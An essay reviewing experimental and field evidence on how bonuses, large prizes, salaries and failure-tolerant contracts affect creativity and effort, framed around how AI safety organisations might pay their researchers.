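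Sawyer's *When Rewards Kill Creativity* explains Amabile's idea using her analogy of a maze. People who only want the prize at the exit take the most direct path, while people who enjoy the maze try other paths and tolerate dead ends. Sawyer adds that believing in a cause is not enough for the highest creativity if the work is tedious. That would be a problem for a safety organisation that relied only on its staff's belief in its mission, though Grant and Berry's studies suggest that wanting to help does increase creativity when people also find the work interesting.

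Amabile later revised her theory substantially. In the new version, which Kim describes, rewards can support creativity if they give people useful information and leave them free to work their own way, or if people are very interested to begin with. This is more plausible than the original claim but harder to test, because one can call a bonus controlling or supportive after seeing whether creativity fell or rose. The theory can be tested only if somebody classifies the bonus before seeing the results.

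### The candle problem

Popular arguments against bonuses for creative work often rely on a puzzle that the psychologist Karl Duncker published in 1945. Participants get a candle, matches and a box of tacks, and must attach the candle to a wall so that no wax drips on the table or floor. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle on it. People find this hard because they think of the box as a container for the tacks.

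In 1962, Sam Glucksberg offered some participants $5 for being among the fastest quarter to solve the puzzle and $20 (more than $200 in today's money) for being the fastest. The prizes helped when the tacks lay beside an empty box, which made the puzzle easy. When the tacks were in the box, fewer people solved the puzzle with prizes than without, and those who did took longer. In Behavioral Scientist's *How Incentives Hinder Innovation*, the psychologists John Kounios and Mark Beeman apply this finding to grant deadlines, which they think discourage insight. Polka (2014), in *How competitive should science be*, uses the same puzzle to question whether scientists should compete so hard for funding and jobs.

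This evidence comes from one puzzle, and attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Ramm, Tjøtta and Torsvik (2013) gave the harder version to 79 students working alone. Without prizes, 77% solved it, in an average of 5.4 minutes. With prizes, 72% solved it, in an average of 6.5 minutes. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from roughly 24 percentage points worse with prizes to 14 points better, so the experiment can't rule out a harmful effect. Kleine (2021), in *No eureka! Incentives Hurt Creative Breakthrough Irrespective of the Incentives' Frame*, did find that money reduced performance, whether people stood to gain a bonus or to lose one.

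In the experiment by Ramm and colleagues, working with a partner made more difference than money did. All 25 pairs solved the puzzle, in an average of 3.2 minutes. Two people should be faster than one, since either can have the insight, so the researchers also matched up solo participants at random and counted the better result of each two. These artificial pairs took 4.4 minutes.

Prizes for speed quite possibly make sudden insight harder. But the candle problem has essentially one solution, and extra effort is little use to someone taking the wrong approach. Sarrazin describes small experiments by Kachelmeier and colleagues in which incentives did harm when a problem had a single solution but increased creativity when the same problem allowed several. Training may also help. In *Performance Incentives, Divergent Thinking Training, and Creative Problem Solving*, Huo (2020) found that people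 paid for each success solved insight problems better if they had practised divergent thinking (coming up with many different ideas).

AI safety research sometimes resembles the candle problem, in that progress depends on seeing that everyone has framed a question wrongly, although few of its problems have a single hidden answer and a 15-minute limit. For example, a researcher who gets a bonus for quickly improving a filter against dangerous requests may never ask whether a filter is the right defence.

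### Did people know that creativity paid?

Robert Eisenberger and his colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Amabile. In a series of experiments, they found that rewards for creative work made people more creative. People who expected a reward also felt freer, which contradicts the claim that rewards undermine people's sense of acting by choice.

In *Creativity and Incentives*, Charness and Grieco repeat the old objection that, in such experiments, offering a reward may also tell people that the experimenter wants something creative. People asked to title a short story will normally suggest a sensible title, but if they hear that creative titles earn money, they know to suggest a strange one. Suppose that knowing this adds 8 points to a creativity score while the money itself takes away 3. The rewarded group will score 5 points higher, and the experimenter will conclude that money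 helps. To separate the two effects, the experimenter has to tell the unpaid group to be creative as well.

Amabile's story experiment had the reverse problem, because the children had promised only to tell a story, and a dull one would have kept the promise. In University of Illinois' *To kick-start creativity, offer money, not plaudits, study finds*, the marketing researcher Ravi Mehta makes the same criticism of the older literature, saying that most of it studied children who did not know that the reward was for creativity. In five experiments, Mehta and two colleagues offered people rewards specifically for being creative. Money made their work more original, but the promise of social recognition did not, apparently because people who expected an audience were afraid of looking odd. Mehta thinks recognition would work better in professions where everyone expects originality. Safety research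 may be one of these, although a newcomer who hopes to impress a small circle of senior researchers could easily avoid unusual ideas.

A 2012 meta-analysis by Kristin Byron and Shalini Khazanchi partly reconciles the two camps. Rewards for creativity tended to increase it, while rewards for finishing a task or for general good performance tended to reduce it slightly. Rewarding creativity helped more when people received positive feedback focused on the task and when they had more choice in what they did. By this classification, a bonus for each published paper is the wrong kind of reward for encouraging creativity, since a paper can be publishable without being original.

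However, a reward for creativity gives people both a financial incentive and information about what the payer wants. Most safety researchers already know that their employers want new ideas, so a bonus for originality would probably do less for them than it did for the participants in these studies.

### When people cannot tell what will score

People who know they will be paid for creativity may still not know how to be more creative. Charness and Grieco tested this by comparing closed tasks, in which participants had to combine a given set of elements within fixed constraints, with open tasks, in which they could produce something new without restrictions. Some participants received a flat payment, while others competed in a tournament where pay depended on how their work ranked against other people's. The tournament increased creativity in the closed tasks but not in the open ones. Telling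 people their rank, with no money attached, increased it in both.

The explanation Charness and Grieco offer is that people facing an open task are unsure what the judges want, so they cannot turn extra effort into a better score. The effort model from the discussion of crowding out can show why this matters. Let $q$ be how much of the rewarded result a unit of effort produces on average. If each unit of that result earns $p$, the best choice of effort is

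$$e = pq + m(p)$$

where $m(p)$ is again the enjoyment a person gets from each unit of effort. Take the earlier example, in which pay of 3 reduced enjoyment from 10 to 8. In a closed task where effort reliably produces results, $q$ is 1 and effort still rises from 10 to 11. In an open task where half the effort leads nowhere, $q$ is 0.5 and effort falls to 9.5. The same bonus, with the same loss of enjoyment, raises effort in one task and lowers it in the other. The two effects cancel out when $q$ is two thirds.

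Safety research includes both closed and open tasks. "Make this model refuse more requests for weapons instructions without refusing more harmless ones" is fairly closed, because anyone can measure success. "Find a danger that nobody has described yet" is very open. A bonus might help with the first task but have no effect on the second, or even harm it.

Bradler, Neckermann and Warnke (2016), in *Incentivizing Creativity*, ran a much larger experiment, with more than 1,000 people, on a task somewhere between open and closed. Participants had three minutes to list unusual uses for a sheet of paper, then a tin can, then a cord. They knew how the experimenters would score their answers. Every feasible use earned a point, so a tin can could be a flowerpot or a drum but not a television, and variety and originality earned further credit. Other participants did a routine task, dragging sliders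 on a screen to exactly the halfway mark.

Each group had one "employer" and four "workers" on a fixed wage. After the first round, the employer could offer a prize to the two best workers or give all four a gift half as large, which cost the same in total. The prize increased performance by a similar amount in both tasks. In a final round with no extra money, past winners still did better than comparable people who had never competed, and losers returned to their old level. Deci's puzzle experiment would lead one to expect the opposite.

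The gift is more relevant to a safety organisation, because it raised people's fixed pay without asking for anything in return. Workers on the slider task responded by working harder. Those on the creative task did not, though there was no sign that the gift did any harm. Additional experiments suggested that those on the creative task couldn't judge how much an extra idea would be worth to the employer, so they had no clear way to repay the gift. A raise might fail to increase a researcher's creative output for the same reason.

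Other experiments have found less benefit from performance pay. Sarrazin describes a 2016 study by Erat and Gneezy in which both payment per result and competition made people work harder but didn't make their work more creative. Competition reduced creativity, mainly among women. Sarrazin's own tournaments, in which groups competed for bonuses, also tended to help less in groups with more women. An organisation that ranks its researchers for bonuses could therefore lose ideas from some of its staff, even if the average effect is good.

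In *How do Incentives Affect Creativity?* (2012), Eckartz and colleagues compared a flat fee, payment per result and a tournament on a word task, and found that differences in skill mattered far more than differences in pay. The payments also made hardly any difference to adding numbers or solving an intelligence test, so the study doesn't show that creative work responds less to pay than other work does. Bradler and colleagues suggest that everyone was already trying hard, which would leave little for any payment to improve.

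### Teams in escape rooms

One weakness of these experiments is that people who sign up to list uses for a tin can may have little interest in the task to begin with, so payment could not reduce it much. *The Effect of Incentives in Non-Routine Analytical Team Tasks* (Englmaier, Grimm and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by studying customers who had paid to play an escape game, in which a team has an hour to get out of a room by solving a series of puzzles. The researchers offered randomly chosen teams a bonus of about €10 a person for finishing within 45 minutes. The customers did not know they were in an experiment.

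The bonus more than doubled the share of teams that finished in 45 minutes. Mentioning the same target without money did not produce the improvement, while a bonus for finishing within the normal hour did, so the challenge of a 45-minute target does not fully explain the effect. The researchers then hired 268 teams of students to play, expecting them to be less keen than paying customers, and the bonus again more than doubled the success rate. The bonus therefore helped customers who came for fun about as much as it helped students who were paid to take part.

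Teams could ask the staff for up to five hints without losing the bonus. The bonus made no significant difference to how often customers asked, but it made the students ask more. People who enjoyed the puzzles wanted to solve them themselves, while people who had come for the money were more willing to use hints when finishing faster earned them more. Someone who takes a hint in an escape room loses only the pleasure of discovery. In research, the equivalent would be adapting a known method instead of looking for a new one, and the employer would lose the original work it wanted.

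Part of the gain seems to have come from better organisation. Student teams with a bonus wanted a leader more, and in a further experiment with 281 customer teams, encouraging people to choose a leader improved performance about as much as the bonus had. A research manager who could get the same coordination without a bonus scheme would avoid its risks.

Escape rooms require people to think in unusual ways, but every puzzle is designed to be solvable, and the team knows at once when a solution works. In the model, $q$ is high. The results are good evidence that bonuses don't destroy people's ability to solve hard problems together. They are weaker evidence about research where nobody knows whether a solution exists.

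### Paying for attempts

If people don't know how to be original on demand, an employer could pay them for something they can control, such as the number of ideas they try. *Piece-Rate Incentives and Idea Generation* (Laske, Römer and Schröder, 2024) found that paying people for ideas increased the number that were both good and original. Paying for any idea worked at least as well as making the payment depend on quality or originality.

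Sarrazin's experiment with two-word clues tested this in groups and tracked the ideas from invention to final choice. It had 480 clue writers and 160 guessers. Groups could not use the most obvious clues, such as "blow", "breeze" or "squall" for "wind". Members thought of clue pairs alone, commented on each other's, revised their own and then chose one together.

Some groups earned a flat €13 a person. The others each competed against four rival groups, and each member earned between €8 and €20 depending on the group's rank. Some sessions ranked groups by the number of valid clue pairs they produced, some by the originality of the final pair, and some by how quickly another participant could guess the word from that pair. The average payment was always €13, so the experiment changed what pay depended on but not the average amount.

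Groups that competed on quantity produced about 7.2 clue pairs per word, compared with 5.4 under flat pay. Their clues were also 0.29 standard deviations more original on average, although the groups weren't paid for originality. This makes sense because people tended to think of obvious clues first and stranger ones later. Much of the improvement seems to have come from groups spending longer on ideas and producing more of them.

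Competing on originality did not make the clues more original or lead people to put in noticeably more effort, but it did make the final clues easier to guess. Sarrazin suggests that payment may have weakened people's own wish to be original, or that they didn't understand what would count as original. The second explanation fits Charness and Grieco's results and seems more likely, since a computer calculated the originality scores from distances between words.

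A final clue counted as innovative if it was in the top quarter for originality and the guesser found the word within three attempts. Under flat pay, 4.6% of clues met this standard, compared with about 11% when groups competed on quantity, 9% when they competed on quality and 7% when they competed on originality. Only the quantity groups clearly beat flat pay. They did not clearly beat the originality groups, since the gap was 4 percentage points and its margin of error was about 6, by a rough calculation from the published standard errors. On a different measure, which averaged originality and quality, all three kinds of competition beat flat pay by fairly similar amounts.

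The groups tended to discard their most original clues, whatever they were paid for. Clues averaged 61.8 for originality when first written, 60.8 after revision, and 59.4 among those the groups finally chose. Sarrazin calls this a bias against originality. It could also be good judgement, since more original clues tended to be harder to guess, and Sarrazin measured quality only for the final clue. The groups competing on originality are the best evidence for a bias, because they had a financial reason to choose their most original clue but either couldn't recognise it or didn't dare to use it.

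A safety organisation could easily have the same problem. It might pay generously for new ideas and then reject the best ones in a meeting because everyone prefers a project that sounds feasible. Higher pay would not fix that. It might help to let people develop ideas alone before a group discusses them and to judge originality separately from feasibility, as Sarrazin recommends.

Paying for attempts also has risks, such as researchers dividing one finding into several papers. In *Input versus Output Incentives in Idea Generation* (2025), Blaufus, Piehl and Schröder compared paying people for what they put into a task with paying them for what they produce. According to Sarrazin, both kinds of payment increased the number of innovative ideas, but payment for output led to less complex ones. If researchers respond in the same way, a bonus for results would push them towards simple projects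 that they can be sure of finishing. That would seriously harm a field that needs some people to work on difficult problems for years.

### When people choose how they are paid

*Experimental Examination of the Incentive and Sorting Effects of Pay-for-Performance* (Kim, 2025) provides the strongest recent evidence for performance pay. Kim recruited adults for creative tasks meant to resemble workplace tasks, and based the bonus sizes on what American companies pay. Participants worked under fixed pay, a small performance bonus or a large one. Kim assigned the schemes at first and later let participants choose.

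People did more creative work under the small bonus than under fixed pay, and more still under the large one. This counts against the theory that performance pay harms creativity by making people feel controlled, since a larger bonus should then feel more controlling and do more harm. It also suggests that the small bonus was large enough to help, unlike the low pay in Gneezy and Rustichini's experiments.

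Performance pay helped much more when people had more autonomy in how they did the task. Both sides in the old dispute can accept this result. Deci's followers think that autonomy protects people from feeling controlled, and economists would say that a bonus can't do much for someone who has no freedom to change how they work. Either way, if a safety organisation offers bonuses, it should let researchers decide how to do the work.

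The gap widened when people could choose their pay scheme. Kim argues that experiments without this choice exaggerate the harm of performance pay, because they force it on people who dislike it. Real employees can leave, and in 2019 American workers quit at a rate of 28% a year. This is a fair criticism of many of the experiments that found harm, but the larger gap does not mean that choice made everyone more creative.

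In a hypothetical workforce, half the people are confident and half are cautious. The confident people score 8 under performance pay and 7 under fixed pay, while the cautious people score 4 under either. If an experimenter assigns the schemes at random, the average is 6 under performance pay and 5.5 under fixed pay, a gap of 0.5. If people choose their own scheme, and the confident ones all choose performance pay while the cautious ones all choose fixed pay, the averages are 8 and 4. The gap is now eight times as large, mostly because of a selection effect. The whole workforce still averages 6, the same as if everyone had performance pay. To raise the average above 6, the employer would have to attract confident people from elsewhere.

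### From word games to research

In Sarrazin's experiment, each additional idea took a person about a minute. If one idea in 50 is excellent, someone who has 20 ideas has a 33% chance of at least one excellent idea, and someone who has 30 has a 45% chance. Paying for quantity works well here because an extra attempt takes very little time and does not make the others worse.

Research projects are different because each one can take months. Suppose a researcher can do three careful projects a year, each with a 10% chance of an important result. That gives a 27% chance of at least one important result a year. If the researcher rushes through four projects to earn a bonus for quantity, and haste cuts the chance for each to 6%, the chance of at least one falls to 22%. Paying for attempts therefore makes most sense for the quick parts of research, such as listing possible projects or running small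 pilot experiments. For instance, a fellowship could ask for 20 short proposals before anyone commits to one, without paying per paper.

Feedback is also far slower in research. Sarrazin's groups learned their scores after every round, and Englmaier's teams knew they had succeeded when they got out of the room. A safety researcher might wait years to find out whether an idea was good, and even then there may be no clear answer for methods meant to control systems that don't exist yet. This makes $q$ low, and performance pay does the least good when $q$ is low. A manager can raise $q$ by rewarding something easier to measure, such as a score on a standard test, but then researchers have a reason to improve the score instead of reducing the danger.

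A more basic difference is that the experimenters in these studies chose the problem. Researchers' choice of what to work on often affects the value of their work more than anything else they do, and none of these experiments measured that choice. The students' use of hints and the simpler ideas that Blaufus and colleagues found both suggest that paying for results could lead researchers to choose worse problems.

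The experiments also provide little evidence about how *much* to pay. Sarrazin kept average pay the same across groups, so the flat-pay groups did worse because their pay did not depend on results, not because it was too high or too low. Only Bradler and colleagues' gift resembles a raise, and creative output stayed about the same. But the gift covered a single three-minute round and was too small to change anyone's finances the way a real raise might, such as by letting them pay off a student loan or give up a second job.

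## Can a reward be so large that performance falls?

Most of the bonuses in the creativity experiments were worth only a few euros or dollars, too little to make anyone nervous, while a lab's offer can change a person's life. Psychologists say people "choke under pressure" when they perform worse because more depends on the result. To test whether money alone can cause this, some economists have run experiments in poorer countries, where an ordinary research budget can pay for prizes that are very large by local standards.

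### Six games in rural India

*Large stakes and big mistakes* (Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues, 2009) reported the best-known experiments of this kind. In late 2002, assistants from a local college had 87 residents of a rural Indian town play six games, one person at a time. In each game, players won the full prize for reaching a "very good" target, half for reaching only a "good" one, and nothing otherwise.

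The researchers randomly set each person's maximum prize at 4, 40 or 400 rupees per game. People in rural India spent an average of about 495 rupees a month, so 400 rupees was more than three weeks' spending. At that level, a perfect score in all six games would have earned nearly five months' spending.

The 2005 working paper by Ariely and colleagues gives the results for each game. These are the average shares of the available prize money that players won:

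| Game | 4 rupees | 40 rupees | 400 rupees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing metal pieces into a frame (creativity) | 27% | 38% | 5% |
| Repeating a sequence of lights (concentration) | 48% | 47% | 24% |
| Recalling the last three digits heard (concentration) | 54% | 55% | 40% |
| Steering a ball through a maze (motor skill) | 43% | 27% | 16% |
| Throwing balls at a target (motor skill) | 18% | 32% | 22% |
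| Rolling a ball along two rods (motor skill) | 23% | 22% | 10% |
| All six | 35% | 37% | 20% |

Raising the prize from 4 to 40 rupees made no difference overall, but raising it to 400 cut the share of the available money that people won by almost half. The researchers had expected performance in the concentration games to hold up, but it fell too. The fall was statistically clear in only three of the six games (the frame, the lights and the maze). In the throwing game, people playing for 400 rupees did slightly better than those playing for 4.

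The frame puzzle had the most striking result. Eight of the nine pieces go in easily, but the ninth fits only if the player packs them all in a particular way. In the four minutes allowed, 8 of the 28 people offered the smallest prize solved it, compared with 13 of the 30 offered the middle prize and 3 of the 29 offered the largest. The researchers called this a creativity task, but it is closer to the candle problem than to open-ended research.

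They also tested 24 undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) near the end of a semester, when students tend to be short of money. In one task, students had four minutes to find the two numbers that add up to 10 in each of up to 20 grids of 12 numbers. In the other, they alternately pressed two keys as fast as they could. Each student did both tasks once for up to $30 and once for up to $300, and earned nothing below a minimum score. With the larger prize, they pressed keys faster but solved fewer grids. This suggests that the money increased effort, but that effort was not enough when the task required thinking.

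In a third experiment, 39 students at the University of Chicago solved sets of three anagrams for 33 cents a word. They solved an average of 1.16 when working privately and 0.67 when the others were watching. The payment was the same either way, so this is evidence about audiences, not large prizes. Ariely and colleagues nevertheless count it among the eight of nine tasks in which they say higher incentives led to worse performance.

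### How pressure could do harm

One explanation is over-arousal. In 1908, the psychologists Robert Yerkes and John Dodson found that rodents learned to avoid an electric shock fastest when the shock was moderate. Later psychologists proposed that people also perform best at a moderate level of arousal. *An experimental paradigm to manipulate physiological arousal using consecutive successes* notes that some studies of monetary incentives have found this pattern and others have not, perhaps because most research compares only two conditions, pressure and no pressure.

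Another explanation is that pressure makes people focus on themselves. A basketball player who starts thinking about how their wrist moves may miss a shot they usually make automatically. This applies mainly to well-practised physical skills, so it seems less relevant to research.

The explanation most relevant to creative work is that strong motivation narrows attention. A person concentrating hard on the obvious approach is less likely to notice an odd connection. The prize can also distract people, since someone thinking about what to do with the money has less attention left for the problem.

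Carpenter and Benscheidt (2019), in *Advanced Counter-Biasing*, use a model in which effort and pressure work against each other. In slightly different notation, the probability of success is

$$s = \frac{e}{e + r + kV}$$

where $e$ is effort, $r$ is bad luck, $V$ is the prize for succeeding and $k$ is how sensitive the person is to pressure. Suppose that $r$ is 5 and $k$ is 0.1. With a prize of 5 and an effort of 10, the chance of success is about 65%. If the prize rises to 50 and the person works 40% harder, the chance falls to 58%. For someone who doesn't feel pressure at all ($k = 0$), the same extra effort raises the chance from 67% to 74%. A large prize can therefore help some people and harm others, even if everyone tries harder.

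### More thinking, few better answers

A much larger experiment found that large rewards increased effort without the collapse in performance. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that people often get wrong. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5. In other problems, students judged the probability of a disease after a positive test, chose which cards to turn over to check a rule, or estimated a quantity after seeing an irrelevant number.

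The students first answered two questions with no bonus. They then answered two of a different kind for a bonus of either $1.30 or $130, the larger of which was slightly more than the median participant's monthly income. Students offered the larger bonus spent about 40% longer on each question because of it. But it clearly improved their answers only on problems like the bat and ball, where the share of correct answers rose from 38% to about 48%. On the more abstract versions of the disease and card problems, scores were slightly but not significantly lower with the larger bonus. The results rule out an improvement of more than 3 or 4 percentage points on those problems.

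Enke and colleagues had asked 68 economists and students to predict the results, and the forecasters expected, on average, that performance would improve by about a quarter when the bonus went from small to very large. The experimenters explain the disappointing result by saying that effort can stop people from blurting out their first answer but doesn't give them the right way of looking at a problem. Students who spent an extra minute on a question were only about one percentage point more likely to get it right.

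That sounds a lot like being stuck in research. Someone who has misunderstood why a model deceives its users may work longer for a large bonus and still misunderstand it. However, the problems in Enke's experiment have known answers, and participants did not have weeks to read, talk to colleagues or try a different approach.

Performance fell in India but not in Nairobi, even though the prizes for a single game or question were roughly similar relative to what participants normally spent. One plausible reason is time. The Nairobi students had up to 100 minutes for a session meant to last about an hour, so they could respond to the bonus by slowing down. In India, people had only a few minutes or a fixed number of attempts. A researcher with a year to finish a project is more like the Nairobi students in this respect.

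### Repeating the number task

Three later studies used the MIT number task, and none found a significant fall in average performance at higher pay. No replication of the six Indian games has turned up. Replication seems especially worthwhile because Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"*, could not reproduce an unrelated study of deadlines that Ariely co-wrote. That failure is not evidence against the work on large prizes.

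*The roles of selection and practice in mitigating negative responses* (Macera, 2025) reports the closest repeat. Macera offered 293 students in Chile either about $13 or about $133 for solving ten grids, with more for each extra one. For the larger prize, students who had answered a general advertisement and had little practice solved 6% fewer grids, though the difference was not significant. Those who had answered an advertisement asking whether they were fast at adding solved 12% more, and students randomly chosen to practise for up to 20 minutes solved 9% more.

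Professional researchers have chosen their work and practised it for years, so they should be more like the last two groups. The comparison is imperfect, since nobody has practised a new research problem. But a finding about people who are new to a puzzle is a poor basis for predicting how experts will respond to money.

Carpenter and Benscheidt gave 199 American students the same task for $5 and for $50. The average score rose from 7.5 grids to 8.2, but 42% of students did worse for the larger prize, which the researchers count as choking. That definition is probably too broad, because scores vary between rounds for many reasons. Even if money had no effect, nearly half the students would do worse in the round with the larger prize.

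Their more convincing result comes from telling randomly chosen students that they would receive any winnings from the $50 round after a two-month delay. These students were about 14 percentage points less likely to do worse for the larger prize, and they won 45% of the money on offer, compared with 31% for students who expected immediate payment. The delay mostly helped people who care much more about money now than money later. In the model, a distant $50 feels smaller, so $V$ falls and the pressure eases.

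Holst-Hansen and Bergenholtz (2020), in *Does the size of rewards influence performance in cognitively demanding tasks?*, ran a preregistered experiment with 149 people in Denmark, using the number task and anagrams. Some earned five times as much per correct answer as others, but performance, reported effort and enjoyment did not differ significantly. The sample was big enough that a fall as large as the one at MIT would very probably have shown up. However, people were paid for each correct answer and had no threshold to reach, so a single mistake cost them little, and even the higher payments were too small to be life-changing.

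Based on these results, choking seems to happen to some people in some conditions rather than being a general effect of large rewards. The Indian experiment still deserves some weight because its prizes were much larger relative to participants' incomes than those in the American and Danish studies.

Large payments might also harm motivation without making anyone choke under pressure. *Don't pay the highly motivated too much* (2023) describes an experiment that measured the motivation of members of the general public before, during and after payment. A small payment increased performance as much as a large one did. The large payment strongly crowded out motivation among people who were highly motivated at the start, while neither payment did so among those who weren't. This is worrying for safety organisations, whose applicants often care a great deal about the work. But like Deci's puzzle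 experiment, the study is a weak guide to the effects of a permanent salary.

### A prize and a salary

In nearly all these experiments, people stood to gain or lose a large sum on one short performance. By contrast, a researcher with a high salary, such as $500,000 a year, earns the same amount even if today's experiment fails.

In the model, $V$ is the difference between what a person gets if they succeed and what they get if they fail. A fixed salary is the same in both cases, so it does not affect $V$. Someone with a $150,000 salary and a $100,000 bonus for one successful demonstration has more at stake in that demonstration than a colleague with a guaranteed $500,000 does, despite earning at most half as much. The model leaves out the possibility that highly paid people feel they must justify their salaries, which could also be stressful, and none of these experiments tested that.

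Ariely and colleagues suggest that a higher fixed wage may reward top workers better than a very large performance bonus. They also suggest that the risk of choking under pressure may help explain why so many people still work for a plain salary.

Salaries are only as secure as the job, though. Suppose a researcher earns $500,000 at a lab and could earn $150,000 elsewhere, so losing the job would cost them $350,000 a year. If one failed project raises the chance of dismissal by two percentage points, the expected loss is $7,000 a year, which is little pressure at that salary. If the whole team expects layoffs after the next model release, the expected loss is far larger. A lower-paid researcher at a charity may have less to lose because other jobs pay about the same, unless they have no savings or need the job to stay in the country.

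Lab pay most resembles the experiments when a large bonus depends on a single result by a fixed date, such as finishing a set of safety tests before a model's release. That bonus could also tempt people to do the tests badly. A bonus based on a year's work puts less weight on any one day, and a researcher can recover from a bad month.

Equity usually creates less of this pressure than its size suggests, because one researcher's work rarely has much effect on the share price. Carpenter and Benscheidt's result also suggests that money due in several years is less distracting than money due within days. The exception is equity that an employee will lose unless they reach a target soon. Their reaction may depend on whether they see the shares as a possible gain or as something they already own. *Reappraisal of incentives ameliorates choking under pressure* describes earlier experiments in which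 choking on a difficult physical task depended on how much people disliked losses and whether they were trying to win money or avoid losing it.

Promotion contests can also raise the stakes, since several people compete for one much better-paid position. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024) argues that close competition puts particular pressure on the stronger contestant, who also does worse when the next opponent is strong. An article published by the World Economic Forum (2017) reports that contests among athletes can encourage so much risk-taking that average performance falls, and warns companies against copying them. That warning applies less clearly to research, where one excellent idea can be worth more than many competent ones. A contest that led people to try stranger projects might be useful even if most failed, but it would be harmful if people instead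 took risks with the accuracy of their results.

High salaries probably create the most pressure for people who do not have them yet. To an applicant earning $80,000, a lab job at $400,000 is a very large prize, and a two-hour coding test or a single interview may decide who gets it. That is much closer to the Indian games than an established researcher's normal week is. A fellow who hopes a final presentation will lead to such a job is in a similar position, and may well choose a safer project to have something to present.

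## What kinds of pay have helped scientists, inventors and artists?

A research project can take years and look like a failure for most of that time. Whether people try something new may therefore depend as much on what happens to them if they fail early as on what they earn if they succeed. Experiments with escape rooms and word games can't test this well, so evidence from people who create things for a living is more useful. But that evidence is harder to interpret, because generous funding usually gives scientists more time, freedom and equipment as well as more secure pay.

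### When failing early costs little

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a researcher who chooses between a known method and a new one in each of two periods. Suppose the known method works half the time, and the new one has a 40% chance of working at first. If the new method works, the researcher learns that it is probably a good one, and its chance of working again rises to 90%. If it fails, its chance of working next time falls to about 7%, so the researcher goes back to the known method.

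Someone who uses the known method twice can expect one success in total. Someone who starts with the new method can expect

$$0.4 + (0.4 \times 0.9) + (0.6 \times 0.5) = 1.06$$

Exploring is worse in the first period (0.4 against 0.5), but it is better in the second (0.66 against 0.5) because the researcher has by then learned which method to use.

More generally, let $x$ be the known method's chance of success, $y$ the new method's chance at first, and $z$ its chance after an early success. Exploring gives the higher total if

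$$y \ge \frac{x}{1 + z - x}$$

In the example, $y$ has to be at least 0.357. If the researcher has five periods instead of two, an initial chance of about 19% is enough, because there is more time to benefit from a discovery. Manso points out that a lower chance is also enough for a team whose members can all use what one of them discovers. A safety organisation that publishes its methods for the whole field should therefore want its researchers to take more risks than their own careers would justify.

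If the employer pays a bonus for success in the first period, the researcher does better with the known method, while a bonus for success in the second period makes exploring the better choice. If every success earns the same bonus, exploring earns on average only 0.06 of a bonus more, so a researcher who dislikes risk, or finds the new method harder work, may stay with the known one. A fixed salary gives the researcher no financial reason to prefer either method or to work hard, so both choices depend on the researcher's own interest.

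Manso concludes that the best contract for encouraging exploration tolerates or even rewards early failure, and pays well for later success. Under such a contract, someone who succeeds and then fails can earn less than someone who fails twice. This can encourage exploration because, in Manso's example, a success followed by a failure is about six times as likely from someone who used the known method throughout as from someone who explored, while two failures are slightly more likely from someone who explored.

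A high salary could discourage exploration if the job is insecure. To extend the example, suppose a lab dismisses anyone who fails in the first period, and pays those who remain a $100,000 bonus for success in the second. A researcher whose salary is $50,000 more than they could earn elsewhere can expect to gain $56,000 by exploring and $50,000 by using the known method. If the salary is $350,000 more, they can expect $176,000 by exploring and $200,000 by using the known method, so the known method is better. The threat of dismissal causes this change, because exploring is better at any salary if the lab guarantees the job for both periods.

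Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the theory with a computer game in which people ran a lemonade stand for 20 rounds. A letter from the previous manager recommended a recipe and price for the business district, and mentioned that the manager had never tried another location. The most profitable location was actually the school, but only with a very different recipe, so people who moved there could easily lose money at first. The experimenters randomly assigned 144 people to three pay schemes:

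| Pay scheme | Early rounds spent at other locations | People who ended at the school | Average profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the profits from the last ten rounds | 82% | 80% | 111 |
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% | 102 |
| Half the profits from all rounds | 51% | 40% | 96 |

People who earned a share of only the later profits did best, although they took home the least money on average. Those on a fixed wage also explored, but less carefully. They spent about 24 seconds on each decision, compared with 31 for the first group, and fewer of them kept good notes. Among people on a fixed wage, 65% of those who kept good notes found the school, compared with 47% of the rest, though this difference could be chance. The note-takers presumably cared more about the game, so a researcher who loves the work might do better on a salary than the fixed-wage average suggests.

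Other participants also earned a share of later profits, but their game would end after ten rounds if early profits were too low. Among those who got to continue, 45% ended at the school, compared with 65% when the experimenters promised to compensate participants whose game ended early. But the benefit of compensation was not statistically clear when the analysis included people whose game had ended early.

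This is good evidence that the timing of rewards affects how much people explore, but the game was designed to reward exploration. In real research, exploration isn't guaranteed to succeed, and nobody can say in advance when early failures should start to count against someone. The experiment also didn't test the effect of a higher fixed wage, since everyone in the fixed-wage group earned the same amount.

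### The Howard Hughes investigators

In 1980, the biologist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into the third project anyway, knowing that his funding would end if it failed. It succeeded, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for it.

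*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) uses this story to introduce a comparison between NIH grants and a scheme that encourages such gambles, run by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large research charity. The institute funds selected biologists for five years at a time, while a typical NIH grant lasts three. Its biologists can change projects freely, whereas the NIH pays for a particular project. The institute also gives detailed feedback, is lenient at the first review, and gives those it drops two more years of funding.

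The institute seemed to tolerate early failure in practice. It dropped about 16% of investigators at the first review and 28% of the remainder at the second. Investigators' publication and citation counts helped predict the outcome of the second review but not the first.

The institute chooses people who are already very successful, so Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who still relied on federal grants. They estimated each person's chance of appointment from their earlier highly cited papers, federal funding, gender, field and training, and left out 49 people who had no good match in the other group. They gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the investigators, so one with a 50% estimated chance of appointment counted nine times as much as one with a 10% chance. Finally, they compared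 how much each group's output had changed, which removes any constant difference in ability.

By this method, appointment increased the number of papers by 39%, the number among the field's most cited 5% by 55%, and the number among the most cited 1% by 97%. These estimates are imprecise. For the top 1%, the published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 23% to 215%.

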